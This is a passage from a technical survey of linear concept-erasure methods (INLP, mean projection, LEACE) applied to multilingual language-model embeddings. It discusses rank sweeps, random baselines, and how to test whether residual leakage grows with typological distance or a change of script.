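The class means differ only in the first coordinate, because N averages zero in both classes. Deleting that coordinate leaves only noise, so removing one dimension would have been enough.

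If the coordinates were S and N instead, INLP would stop after one round. The two versions contain the same information, so the number of rounds depends on the coordinates as well as the attribute. Jin and colleagues erased an attribute that needs two dimensions from an eight-dimensional version. INLP removed two dimensions when the coordinates were only rotated, but all eight after each of 200 remixings that stretched them. These runs stopped only when the covariance was exactly zero. In a smaller example with a practical stopping rule, weak mixing did not change the count.

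The 100 rounds of INLP in mBERT are therefore not evidence that gender occupies 100 dimensions. A difference in rounds between two languages would not show that one encodes gender in more dimensions, either. Gonen and colleagues used 100 rounds for every language, even where fewer were enough, to keep the erasers the same size.

The choice of classifier adds to the problem. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out that a linear support vector machine finds the widest gap between two classes, so its direction depends mostly on the points near that gap. The many points farther inside each class may still be separable after the projection. Their alternative, **mean projection**, removes the differences between class means, using k − 1 projections for k classes. On GloVe word vectors, a single projection removed gender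 as effectively as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did.

INLP looked better than mean projection on one measure, the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements (0.489 versus 0.373). But Haghighatkhah and colleagues got the same improvement when they followed mean projection with random projections, so the later rounds of INLP seem to act much like random projections.

Correlated labels are another reason INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a classifier trained to find the widest gap between classes may use features of a correlated label even when the attribute's own features would give perfect accuracy. If most nurses in the data are women, a gender classifier may partly use the direction for nursing, and INLP then removes some of the information about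 nursing too.

The test used classifiers that did not rely on the attribute, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never". Whenever contradiction was correlated with the presence of these words, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. The classifiers were not retrained, so part of the drop may only reflect movement of the vectors, not lost information. The theory still predicts some real loss, because further rounds of INLP keep shrinking the vectors.

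*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared the methods on BERT. The table shows the results for erasing 41 types of grammatical relation. Always guessing the most common type would be right 11.4% of the time, and BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy before erasure.

| Eraser | Directions counted | Drop in rank of test vectors | New probe | Word prediction | Word prediction, random directions |
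|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 779 | 629 | 9.7% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 12 | 14.3% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| LEACE | 41 | 31 | 14.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

Mean projection and LEACE did far less damage, although the probe stayed about three points above the floor. The random control did more damage than INLP partly because it removed more dimensions, so comparing the two is less informative than it looks. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so INLP's 779 directions must overlap, and removing them lowered the rank of the test vectors by only 629. Random directions are almost never redundant, so 779 of them should span the whole space, and removing them should leave nothing.

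A count of directions is therefore a poor measure of an eraser's size. Even the 41 directions of mean projection span at most 40 dimensions, since the differences between class means are not independent. The rank of the test vectors is also unreliable. For another label, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that mean projection had raised this rank by 17. A projection can't raise rank, so the numerical threshold for counting a dimension was probably responsible. Computing the rank of I − P, where P is the eraser's matrix, is safer.

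### Running a rank sweep

A rank sweep repeats the recovery test with erasers of increasing size, all fitted on the source language:

1. Find at least 128 directions in the source training data, in a fixed order.
2. For each rank r = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, build a projection that removes the first r directions.
3. Apply it to the source language and to each held-out language.
4. Train new recovery probes, and compute residual recovery in each language.
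5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random projections of the same rank.
6. At every rank, measure the damage to information that the eraser should have kept.
7. Plot all the results against r, with each doubling of r taking the same space on the axis.

For an attribute with two values, LEACE and SAL supply only one direction, while INLP can supply more because it finds one per round. Several directions could also come from taking the difference between class means within groups of source texts. The English biographies cover 28 professions, so they could supply up to 28 gender directions, each computed from people in the same profession. These directions would be less affected by the link between gender and profession, but the estimates would be noisy for professions with few biographies.

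A new probe for another label, such as profession, can measure damage. The label should be as independent of the attribute as possible, or the data should be balanced so that each profession has equal numbers of women and men. Otherwise, a successful eraser will also appear harmful, as happened with profession in the mBERT experiment.

Two further measures need no labels. Saillenfest and Lemberger count how many of each vector's nearest neighbours are still its neighbours after erasure. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues average the cosine between each vector before and after erasure. When they erased grammatical relations, the average was 0.92 for LEACE, 0.83 for mean projection and 0.31 for INLP. Neither measure shows whether the lost information was useful, so both work best alongside a probe.

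### The random baseline

Removing r of d dimensions at random removes, on average, r/d of any fixed vector's squared length. If the vector has length 1, its squared components along any d perpendicular axes add up to 1. When the axes point in random directions, none is favoured, so each squared component averages 1/d, and removing r axes removes r/d on average.

Removing r random dimensions from a d-dimensional vector removes r/d of its squared length on average. For 100 of 768 dimensions, this is 13%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points across draws. The remaining length is √(1 − r/d) of the original, or 93%.

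Measurements agree with this rule. It predicts that removing 41 random dimensions from BERT's vectors leaves a cosine of 0.97 with the originals, and that removing 240 leaves 0.83. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured those same values. *Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) studied how a model's vectors change when a mathematics problem is translated. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose vectors have 3,584 dimensions, 100 random dimensions contained 2.8% of that change, as the rule predicts. The 100 dimensions fitted to translations contained 74.0%.

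A random projection of equal rank is still a lenient comparison. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that such a control doesn't match how much of the model's activity the removed directions carry. Directions chosen by a classifier often carry far more than random ones, so removing them may do more damage for reasons unrelated to the attribute. Punglia and colleagues found that the directions of greatest variation, found without language labels, sometimes captured more of the translation change than directions computed from the language means.

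Jin and colleagues used stronger controls, including 20 random subspaces, another 20 matched for variance, and directions fitted on shuffled labels. A rank sweep would benefit from all three. The shuffled-label control is especially useful for INLP because it reproduces the classifier's bias toward certain directions without the information about the attribute.

### Reading the curves

The next table shows what a sweep would look like in a simple case. The vectors have 768 dimensions with equal scatter in each, and the two classes in the held-out language are four standard deviations apart. The first direction removed is the source attribute direction, and the later ones have no particular relation to the held-out language. Each entry is the accuracy of the best new linear probe on balanced held-out data.

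| Dimensions removed | Same direction in both languages | 60% of squared length shared | Unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 89.7% | 97.7% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 89.6% | 97.7% |
| 32 | 50.0% | 89.2% | 97.5% |
| 128 | 50.0% | 87.6% | 96.6% |

An early drop in both languages suggests that they share their attribute directions. If the held-out curve follows the random control while the source curve falls, the held-out language encodes the attribute in directions that the source language doesn't use. The middle column of the table shows a mix of the two patterns, in which accuracy drops partway early on and then declines no faster than under random removal. The 60% in that column is roughly the overlap between the most similar English and French gender classifiers in mBERT. In this case, removing another 127 dimensions lowers accuracy by only two points,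 so removing more dimensions does little to fix a mismatch between languages.

If recovery declines steadily and stays clearly below the random control, that suggests many later directions are partly shared. If recovery, the damage measures and the random control all drop together at high ranks, the likely cause is general damage. In the simple case above, that happens very late, and the probe would still score about 72% after 700 random dimensions are removed. Real vectors concentrate their variation in fewer dimensions, so the drop may come sooner.

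INLP can need many rounds to remove a single direction, so the rank at which the source curve reaches its floor doesn't measure how many dimensions the attribute occupies. A flat held-out curve can mean that the eraser removes too few directions or the wrong ones. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* found that larger label-free erasers reduced leakage in a collection of US Supreme Court documents but never came close to LEACE with labels. It concludes that a sweep alone can't distinguish these two explanations. In a multilingual test, fitting an eraser on the held-out language helps to tell them apart. If that eraser reaches the floor with one dimension and the source eraser fails with 128, the source eraser is removing the wrong directions.

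Gonen and colleagues' erasure results for held-out languages give one point on such a curve, at up to 100 dimensions. By the bell-curve calculation, erasers from another language left 80% to 85% of the distance between women and men, so they removed 28% to 36% of the squared distance, compared with a random baseline of 13%. This fits partial sharing best, although a random projection of the actual mBERT vectors might remove more or less than the formula predicts.

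### Measured sweeps

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a full sweep over rank (the number of dimensions removed) that measures attribute recovery in held-out languages. Two existing sweeps, one in English and one in a vision-language model, show how much the results depend on the eraser and the type of probe.

The English sweep comes from Saillenfest and Lemberger's work on LEOPARD, a projection designed to match the whole distributions of the classes. They report the number of dimensions kept, so the numbers removed given here are 768 minus their figures. On BERT vectors of biographies, removing 418 dimensions lowered profession accuracy from about 80% to 72.7%, and removing 518 lowered it to 70.1%.

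The versions described earlier removed 618 and 718 dimensions, keeping 150 and 50. Going from 618 to 718 lowered the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe by only 1.8 points, but it lowered profession accuracy by 11.4 points. A linear eraser needs to remove only one dimension for the same attribute, so nearly all of this damage comes from protecting against nonlinear probes. These probes and erasers used only English, and removing this many dimensions could lower recovery in French just by destroying most of the vector.

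Han and colleagues used INLP to erase language identity from models that match captions to images, varying the number of dimensions removed. They then trained a new classifier to recognise which of 13 languages a caption was in, where chance accuracy is 7.7%. To measure damage, they tested how often the model's first choice of caption for an image was correct in five low-resource languages. The table shows the results for MetaCLIP-2, one of their two models.

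| Eraser | Dimensions removed | Language classifier | Correct caption | Correct caption, random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.8% | 44.1% | – |
| INLP | 12 | 96% | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| INLP | 64 | 59% | 42.9% | 43.0% |
| INLP | 128 | 47% | 43.8% | 40.9% |
| LEACE | 12 | 3–5% | 43.0% | 43.6% |

With 13 languages, the counting rule allows LEACE 12 dimensions, and removing them brought the classifier below chance on a different set of captions. INLP removed more than ten times as many and still left recovery at about 43%. The result was similar for the second model, SigLIP-2, where the classifier was still at 50% after 128 dimensions. From the INLP curve alone, one might conclude that language identity is spread over hundreds of dimensions.

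The sweep is a good model for the method, since it has new classifiers, random controls and a measure of damage at each rank. It doesn't show how much of an erased attribute can still be read in held-out languages, because the erased attribute was language itself and the fitting data included all 13 languages.

Removing the full number of dimensions may still fail on new data. Punglia and colleagues removed ten-dimensional subspaces computed from the mean vectors of 11 languages, the most that the counting rule requires. They fitted the subspaces on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. A new linear probe still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy, and larger subspaces fitted to translation differences did no better. The change of problems alone may have caused the eraser to fail. Testing on a held-out language adds a second change, so it is worth testing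 the source eraser on a new source-language corpus as well.

### Choosing the rank without held-out labels

Reporting the lowest of the eight scores that a full sweep produces for each held-out language means using that language's labels to choose the rank. A developer who needs the eraser to work in that language doesn't have those labels. The language would also no longer be held out, because its labels would have helped determine the eraser.

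Choosing the lowest of the eight scores also makes the erasure look more complete than it is, because that score is likely to be low partly by chance. Choosing the best of several probes by their test scores exaggerates recovery in the same way. The bias is smaller than it would be with eight independent scores, because all eight come from the same test items.

Several rules use only source data:

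- **The counting rule.** With LEACE and one source language, the rank is k − 1 and there is nothing to choose. This makes it a good default for the main result.
- **A recovery threshold.** The researcher takes the smallest rank at which a new probe on source selection data comes within, say, one point of its floor. Saillenfest and Lemberger suggest an equivalent rule for LEOPARD.
- **A damage budget.** The researcher takes the strongest erasure within a fixed limit on damage, as Avitan and colleagues did to compare methods. They count only losses of accuracy on the other label, so an improvement there can't offset anything.

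The damage budget also needs a check on how well the attribute can be recovered. Kumar and colleagues examined the common practice of stopping INLP when performance on the main task begins to drop. In one artificial dataset, where the main-task and attribute labels agreed 80% of the time, performance began to drop after seven rounds. By then, the main classifier had become more sensitive to the attribute than before erasure, because the projections had mixed the attribute with the features the classifier used.

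None of these rules is based on how well an eraser works in other languages. If at least two source languages have labels, the researcher can measure this by fitting an eraser on one and testing it on another. Suppose English and French have labels and Spanish is held out. The researcher fits erasers on English, measures recovery in French at each rank, and then does the reverse. The researcher chooses the rank with the lowest average recovery within the damage budget, fits the final eraser on both languages by a procedure fixed in advance, and tests it once on Spanish.

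The rest of the Spanish curve is still worth publishing, marked as an analysis that used Spanish labels. If recovery in Spanish stays high at every rank, choosing a different rank would not have made the eraser work in Spanish.

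## Testing whether leakage grows with typological distance or a change of script

A developer who has no labels in a language would like to use its similarity to the source language to predict how much of the attribute an eraser will leave behind. The natural hypothesis is that more distant languages share fewer attribute directions with the source, so residual recovery should rise with typological distance. No published study appears to have measured residual recovery in enough languages to test this.

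The gender experiment in mBERT provides only weak evidence on this question because it covers just three Indo-European languages, all written in the same alphabet. If leakage grows with distance, a French eraser should work better in Spanish than an English one, since French is closer to Spanish. But the accuracy of new Spanish probes differed by only 0.2 points between the two erasers. The Spanish and English erasers differed by the same amount in French, and neither gap is larger than the sampling error.

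### How researchers measure distance

Many studies take their distances from URIEL, a database of numeric vectors built from descriptions of languages, using the lang2vec tool. The syntax vector records features such as whether the verb comes before the object, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The distance between two languages is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. If one language has 9 of the features, another has 16 and they share 6, the cosine is 6/√(9 × 16) = 0.5, so the distance is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

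These distances can rest on very little data. Toossi, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity*, found that URIEL has no typological features for 31% of its languages and that its distance calculation is ambiguous. *URIEL+* (2024), which presents a revised version, reports that 1,281 of the 4,005 languages with distances in URIEL have only default values. Two such languages may look alike because they share the same defaults. The revision adds confidence scores and, as *Less is More* (2025) describes, several ways of estimating missing values from known ones. For a leakage test, it's worth reporting how many features have recorded values for both languages.

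Grambank is a newer database of grammatical features. *Grambank reveals the importance of genealogical constraints on linguistic diversity* (Skirgård, Haynie and colleagues, 2023) uses it to study how ancestry shapes grammar. The distance between two languages in Grambank is usually the share of features on which they differ. Its coverage is broad rather than focused on widely spoken languages, and it has no entries for German, Spanish, Bulgarian or Romanian.

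Both databases describe grammar, but a model learns from text, so tokenizer overlap is closer to the model's input. One version counts how often each token occurs in a set of sentences and in their translations into another language, then computes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two frequency distributions. The divergence is zero when the frequencies are identical and highest when the languages have no tokens in common. Shared script is the crudest measure because it has only two values, same or different.

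All these measures tend to be correlated. French and Spanish inherited much of their grammar, vocabulary and alphabet from Latin, and neighbouring languages borrow from each other. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, by Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, compares lang2vec distance with Grambank features, two kinds of token overlap and the share of words with a common origin. Every pair of measures had a significant positive correlation.

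Even the features within one database overlap heavily. Harmsen, Garst and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies*, predicted how much pretraining on one of 24 languages helps a model in another. With 387 features, their predictions for languages left out of the fit correlated at 0.71 with the measured values. A single feature reached 0.62, or 0.47 when they chose it without using the left-out language. They conclude that hundreds of features encode one coarse signal.

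Shared ancestry explains part of this redundancy. *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* tests 191 proposed universals of grammar against Grambank and finds support for only about a third of them after allowing for descent and geography. A correlation between leakage and URIEL distance therefore wouldn't show whether grammar, vocabulary, alphabet or family history was responsible.

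### The expected shape of the gradient

If the source and held-out attribute directions meet at an angle θ, the eraser leaves a fraction sin θ of the distance between the classes. If θ grows steadily with typological distance, most of the increase in leakage happens among closely related languages. In the earlier example with three coordinates, residual recovery rises from 0 to 57% as the cosine falls from 1 to 0.9, but only from 84% to 100% as it falls from 0.7 to 0.

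Leakage may grow with distance and then level off, in which case a sample of only distant languages could show high recovery everywhere and no gradient. The three languages in the mBERT experiment may be on the flat part of this curve. A good sample needs very close pairs, such as Portuguese and Galician, as well as unrelated languages. A rank correlation also suits a curve of this shape better than a straight-line fit.

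### Causal directions in fifteen languages

The closest large study concerns directions that control a model's grammar, not directions that a new probe could read. Boguraev and colleagues used a method named distributed alignment search on pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". It has four steps:

1. Record the model's vectors for the two sentences at the same layer and position. Call them b for the singular and s for the plural.
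2. Choose a direction a of length 1, and replace b with b + ((s − b)·a)a. This gives b the plural sentence's value along a and leaves everything at right angles to a unchanged.
3. Adjust a by training until the replacement makes the model continue the singular sentence with "are" instead of "is".
4. Apply the same a to sentence pairs in other languages, and measure how strongly it shifts the model's predictions there.

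Directions learned in one language worked much better in other languages than in the controls, which included unrelated constructions and ungrammatical continuations. They also worked better than in the controls when the two languages shared no script, so shared tokens can't be the whole explanation.

Boguraev and colleagues found that the intervention transferred less strongly between languages that were further apart. They fitted a separate regression for each construction at each of three sentence positions. The table shows the change in the intervention's strength when lang2vec distance increases by one standard deviation. All nine coefficients are significant at p < 0.001.

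| Construction | First position | Second position | Third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb number agreement | −0.577 | −0.558 | −0.432 |
| Gender of pronouns | −0.462 | −0.320 | −0.498 |
| Moved objects in embedded questions | −0.544 | −0.781 | −1.04 |

At three of the six positions for number and gender, distance mattered slightly more in larger models. Language family was a poorer guide than distance. When Boguraev and colleagues grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, the groups only loosely matched the families.

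The results fit the hypothesis but are only indirect evidence for it. Like probe transfer, the intervention can work with only one shared direction, so it measures something like cos θ, while leakage depends on everything outside that direction.

### Russian, Portuguese and a second measure

Among studies of erasure, Shao and colleagues' comes closest to comparing scripts. Their method, IMSAE, removes attribute directions found in several groups of source languages in turn. They used it to remove writers' reputation from the MSEFair posts in English, Portuguese and Russian, fitting the eraser without the test language. They then trained a classifier to recognise helpful posts and measured its fairness gap between writers of high and low reputation.

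| Model | Language left out | Fairness gap, before → after | Accuracy on helpfulness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Portuguese | 16.2 → 1.7 | 78.3% → 58.6% |
| mBERT | Russian | 18.0 → 17.9 | 70.0% → 69.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Portuguese | 22.4 → 9.3 | 82.6% → 64.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Russian | 16.4 → 16.1 | 72.1% → 72.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Portuguese | 20.9 → 11.2 | 81.4% → 63.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Russian | 14.7 → 13.8 | 70.5% → 70.4% |

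The contrast recurs in all three models, but wherever the gap shrank, the classifier also became much worse at its task. A classifier that can barely recognise helpful posts can't treat two groups of writers very differently. When the eraser included Russian data, the Russian gap in mBERT fell to 3.3 and accuracy to 57.7%, so erasure can affect Russian too. The safest reading is that erasers fitted on English and Portuguese hardly affected the directions that matter for this task in Russian.

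Shao and colleagues suggest the Cyrillic script, the case system and word order as possible causes. The sample has only one Cyrillic language, so the data can't separate these causes from each other or from anything else that sets the Russian site apart. Sharing an alphabet with English was also not enough to lower the gap for Portuguese. That gap averaged 16.2 with erasers fitted on English alone and Russian alone, and it dropped only when IMSAE combined the two languages.

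Polish can be roughly compared with Russian, because both are Slavic languages with cases, but Polish uses the Latin alphabet. In mBERT's vectors for the hate-speech tweets, erasure without Polish data reduced the fairness gap from 8.8 to 3.8 for age and from 6.2 to 1.5 for race, but the gender gap rose from 11.6 to 12.0. A case system evidently doesn't always prevent a fairness gap from shrinking. But the attributes and the task differ from those in the Russian data, and none of these numbers measures what a new gender or reputation probe could recover.

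### What unlearning suggests about script

Two unlearning studies vary script more deliberately. Both teach a model facts about invented authors, train it to forget some of those facts in one language, and then ask about them in another. They are only indirect evidence about leakage because they score the model's answers rather than probe its representations.

In *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, Lizzo and Heck compare Hindi in Devanagari with Hindi in Latin letters. They measure forgetting with a p-value and count values above 0.1 as success. After they removed facts from Llama 3 in English, the p-value was 0.174 in romanised Hindi and 0.0396 in Devanagari. Aya 23 showed the same pattern, with 0.149 and 0.0398. Chinese also scored higher in pinyin than in characters.

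However, forgetting could have transferred better to romanised Hindi because Llama 3 handled it better, rather than because of the script itself. Before unlearning, the model's general performance score was 0.53 in romanised Hindi and 0.41 in Devanagari. A p-value is also a poor measure of the size of an effect.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) chose languages that differ from English in family, script or both, along with German, which shares both with English. Turkish shares only the script, Russian only the family, and Chinese neither. When Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts in German, unlearning them in English lowered its German score by 41 points. Unlearning in Russian lowered it by 10, in Turkish by 8 and in Chinese by 3. When the model had learned the facts in Turkish, which is unrelated to the other four languages, unlearning in the other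 Latin-script languages lowered the Turkish score most, by 55 points for English and 29 for German, compared with 17 for Chinese and 16 for Russian.

This suggests that both script and family matter, but each combination of the two contains only one language. English also has far more training data than German or Turkish, and Xiang and colleagues point to training coverage as an influence. They found that adding a single vector per layer recovered about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, so much of what they measured was suppression rather than erasure.

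### When the probe creates the gradient

The distance between languages can affect a probe as well as what the probe measures. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, trained linear probes on XGLM-1.7B, a multilingual model, to tell correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement in seventeen languages. Each probe was then tested on the other sixteen languages, giving 272 ordered pairs. Probes transferred less well as URIEL distance increased (correlation −0.66), which looks like good evidence that distant languages encode agreement differently.

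But in four languages the probes did no better than chance (50%) even on their own language. Accuracy was 37.5% in Hindi, 43.3% in Urdu, 49.3% in Turkish and 49.7% in Arabic. These were four of the five languages most distant from the rest of the sample. Across all seventeen languages, a probe's accuracy on its own language correlated at −0.74 with that language's average distance from the others.

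Without the four languages, the correlation between transfer and distance weakened to −0.47, and distance explained 22% of the variance instead of 43%. The broken probes may not explain the whole change, because removing the most distant languages also narrows the range of distances, which weakens a correlation by itself. Rahbar found only three other sets of four languages whose removal narrows the range as much. Removing them gave correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. The sample therefore can't show how much of the original gradient came from the probes.

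The amount of training data does not explain the failures well. Sixteen languages had 180 training examples each, and the Basque probe reached 75.5% with only 163. Some languages may need more than 180 examples, however.

In a leakage test, a weak probe works the other way, by hiding a gradient. To recover an attribute after erasure, the probe has to find a smaller difference between the classes than before, so a shortage of training data hurts it more. Suppose the classes follow normal distributions with equal spread in d dimensions, and the probe learns the difference between their means from m balanced examples. Its accuracy on new data is approximately

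Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4d/m)))

where δ is the true distance between the classes in standard deviations. The next table applies this formula to a language with 768-dimensional vectors in which the eraser halves the distance, from 3 to 1.5.

| Probe training examples | Before erasure | After erasure | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 93% | 77% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 76% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 47% |
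| 200 | 82% | 61% | 33% |

The vectors are the same in every row, but the apparent leakage falls by almost half. If the close languages have 10,000 labelled words and the distant ones have 200, leakage may seem to decrease with distance when it is constant or even rising. The effect is similar if the model encodes the attribute weakly in distant languages. With 10,000 examples, halving both distances, to 1.5 and 0.75, lowers residual recovery from 60% to 46%.

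Training sets of equal size keep a shortage of labels from distorting the comparison. Plotting the score before erasure against distance shows whether the attribute is harder to read in distant languages. A researcher who leaves out cells in which the probe barely works before erasure should check, as Rahbar did, how this changes the range of distances. If retraining the probes on half the data changes residual recovery a lot, the probes haven't yet recovered most of the information that remains after erasure.

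The best protection against differences in probe quality is to fit erasers on different source languages and compare them in the same test language. The probe, the labels and the score before erasure are then identical, so a weak probe can't make a distant source look better than a close one, although it can still make the difference harder to detect. For example, if leakage grows with typological distance, an eraser fitted on a language related to Turkish, such as Azerbaijani, should leave less of the attribute readable in Turkish than one fitted on English.

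### Counting languages instead of pairs

Seventeen languages give 272 ordered pairs, but the pairs are not independent observations because each language appears in 32 of them. If Turkish vectors are unusual for any reason, the results for all 32 Turkish pairs shift together, and a test that assumes independence treats this one effect as 32 separate pieces of evidence.

Rahbar's steering experiment shows how much the result can depend on whether language pairs are treated as independent. Rahbar steered the model by adding each language's agreement direction to its vectors while it processed the other languages, then measured how much this increased its preference for grammatical sentences. The directions worked better than random ones, and their advantage seemed to shrink with distance, with a correlation of −0.22. The p-value was 0.0006 when the pairs were treated as independent, but 0.155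 when the languages were treated as the units, which is no evidence of a trend.

The second p-value comes from a **Mantel test**, which compares two tables with the same languages in their rows and columns. For leakage, it works as follows:

1. Compute the correlation between the residual recoveries and the distances over all cells off the diagonal.
2. Shuffle the names of the languages in the distance table, moving each language's row and column together.
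3. Compute the correlation again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

Each shuffle moves whole languages, so an unusual language keeps all its unusual cells. The test still works when the recovery table is not symmetric, as here, where an English eraser may leave more of the attribute in Turkish than a Turkish eraser leaves in English. *Out to sea*, a study of fish populations linked by ocean currents, uses the test on directional data and explains that it doesn't inherently need symmetry.

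Having few languages severely limits the test. Three languages have only six orderings, so the p-value can't go below 1/6, however clear the pattern. The mBERT gender experiment therefore could not have produced a significant gradient. Five languages have 120 orderings, which is enough in principle, but a single unusual language can still strongly affect the result.

Shuffling also assumes that the languages are interchangeable, but related languages resemble each other in grammar and probably in leakage too. Shuffling breaks up the families, so the shuffled tables have less structure than two unrelated variables whose values are similar within families, and the p-value comes out too small. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (Guillot and Rousset, 2011) demonstrated this problem for variables that both have such structure, and showed that the partial Mantel test, which many researchers use to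 control for a third variable, does not solve it. The partial test's reliability is still disputed. *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, which applies it to languages, cites studies that disagree about its false positives and one that found it more likely than regression to miss real relationships.

A **mixed-effects model** is a useful complement. It's a regression that gives each language its own adjustment:

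recovery(i, j) = β₀ + β₁ · distance(i, j) + s(i) + t(j) + p(i, j) + error

- i is the source language and j is the test language.
- β₁ is the effect of distance, which the hypothesis predicts is positive.
- s(i) is an adjustment for the source language, which allows for an eraser that works badly everywhere.
- t(j) is an adjustment for the test language, which allows for one that leaks after every eraser.
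- p(i, j) is an adjustment that both directions of a pair share, such as English to Turkish and Turkish to English.

The model treats the adjustments as random draws and estimates how much they vary. Population geneticists use a closely related model for the same reason: each distance involves two populations, as *Gene Flow of a Forest-Dependent Bird across a Fragmented Landscape* explains.

Boguraev and colleagues also used a mixed-effects model, which adjusted for the training language, the test language and the language model, but not for the language pair. The distance between two languages is the same in both directions and in all four language models, so one pair can supply up to eight related observations. They also had to assume that distance has the same effect in every language, because fuller versions of the mixed-effects model did not converge. The direction of the effect is fairly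 secure because it is the same for all nine coefficients, but the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

Neither method removes the effects of common descent. A simple check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one language family at a time. If the gradient disappears without the Romance languages, it may be due more to that family than to typological distance.

### Separating script from structure

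Serbian lets researchers change the script while keeping the grammar the same, because its speakers write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a fixed rule converts one into the other. This works better than comparing a large sample of languages, which separates script from grammar poorly because the two vary together.

*One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared sparse-autoencoder features in five Gemma 3 models for Serbian sentences written in both Latin and Cyrillic. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common, but on average they shared 58% of the features active in at least one of them, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences in different scripts. Paraphrases within one script shared about 54%, so changing the script altered the features slightly less than changing the words. The overlap between scripts rose from 50% in the smallest model to 65% in the largest.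 The study covers only 30 sets of sentences.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They looked in Llama and Gemma models for units (neurons or features) that respond mainly to one language. In most languages, text in its native script shared fewer than 30% of these units with the same text in Latin letters. Romanised text shared almost none with English.

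The two results are compatible, because a model can have many script-specific units and still represent most of a sentence's content in a shared way. Verma and colleagues selected units that distinguish languages, which leaves out units that respond to the same content across languages, while Karne counted every active feature. Familiarity may also matter, since Serbian text is common in both scripts, whereas software produced the romanised versions in the other study.

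Scripts can form separate clusters without causing leakage. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) describes Latin text as spread over a broad region of the representation space, with other scripts in tighter clusters. If switching to Cyrillic added the same vector to every representation, singular and plural nouns would move together. The difference between their means would stay the same, and an eraser fitted on Latin text would still remove it. Leakage occurs only if the change of script also changes the direction that encodes the attribute. None of these studies measured whether this happens, but a recovery test can measure it.

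For grammatical number, a researcher could fit one eraser on Serbian in Latin letters and test it on the following data:

| Test data | Script | Grammar relative to Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| New Serbian sentences, Latin | Same | Same |
| New Serbian sentences, Cyrillic | Different | Same |
| Polish | Same | Close |
| Russian, Cyrillic | Different | Close |
| Russian, romanised | Same | Close |
| Turkish | Same | Distant |
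| Hindi, Devanagari | Different | Distant |
| Hindi, romanised | Same | Distant |

The two Serbian rows differ only in their characters and tokens, so the difference between their results is the effect of script. The Russian and Hindi rows repeat the comparison at greater distances. Comparing Serbian, Polish and Turkish, all in Latin letters, shows the effect of structure within one script. As with translations, both versions of a sentence have to stay in the same data split. The labels come from the original annotation, so they are identical in both scripts.

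Hindi and Urdu are a second test case because their spoken forms are mutually intelligible but their scripts differ. If leakage depends on linguistic structure rather than script, an eraser fitted on Hindi should work well in Urdu. This comparison is less controlled than one between Serbian's two scripts, since Hindi and Urdu differ in formal vocabulary and no exact rule converts one script into the other. In Rahbar's experiment, the probes failed in both languages, so this test needs more labelled data or a different model to be informative.

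Romanising text adds another problem, because the model may have had little training on romanised text. Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026), in *One Form to Transfer Them All*, pretrained models on eight languages in their native scripts, then fine-tuned them to identify what a user wants from a short request. The smallest model scored 71.1 on Hindi in Devanagari, but 33.5 when fine-tuned on romanised Hindi. A model pretrained only on romanised text scored 75.7. Low recovery of the erased attribute after romanisation could therefore mean only that the model processes romanised text poorly. The score before erasure would help to show whether this is the cause.

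Their models would allow a stronger experiment. They trained the same architecture on the same documents in native script, in Latin letters and in a phonetic alphabet. A researcher could fit an eraser on Hindi and test it on Urdu in each kind of model. If a change of script causes leakage, the romanised models should leak less than the native-script ones. English and Spanish, which share an alphabet in both kinds of model, would serve as a control.

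### Training data and tokenisation as rival explanations

Two other explanations could produce a gradient that looks typological. Distant languages often have less training text, so the model may align them poorly with the source language. They also tend to share fewer tokens with it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Cause of leakage | Serbian Latin eraser tested on Cyrillic | Latin-script languages at increasing distance | Distinctive sign |
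|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Little leakage | Leakage rises | Little leakage between Hindi and Urdu |
| Script | Much leakage | No trend | Romanising the test language reduces leakage |
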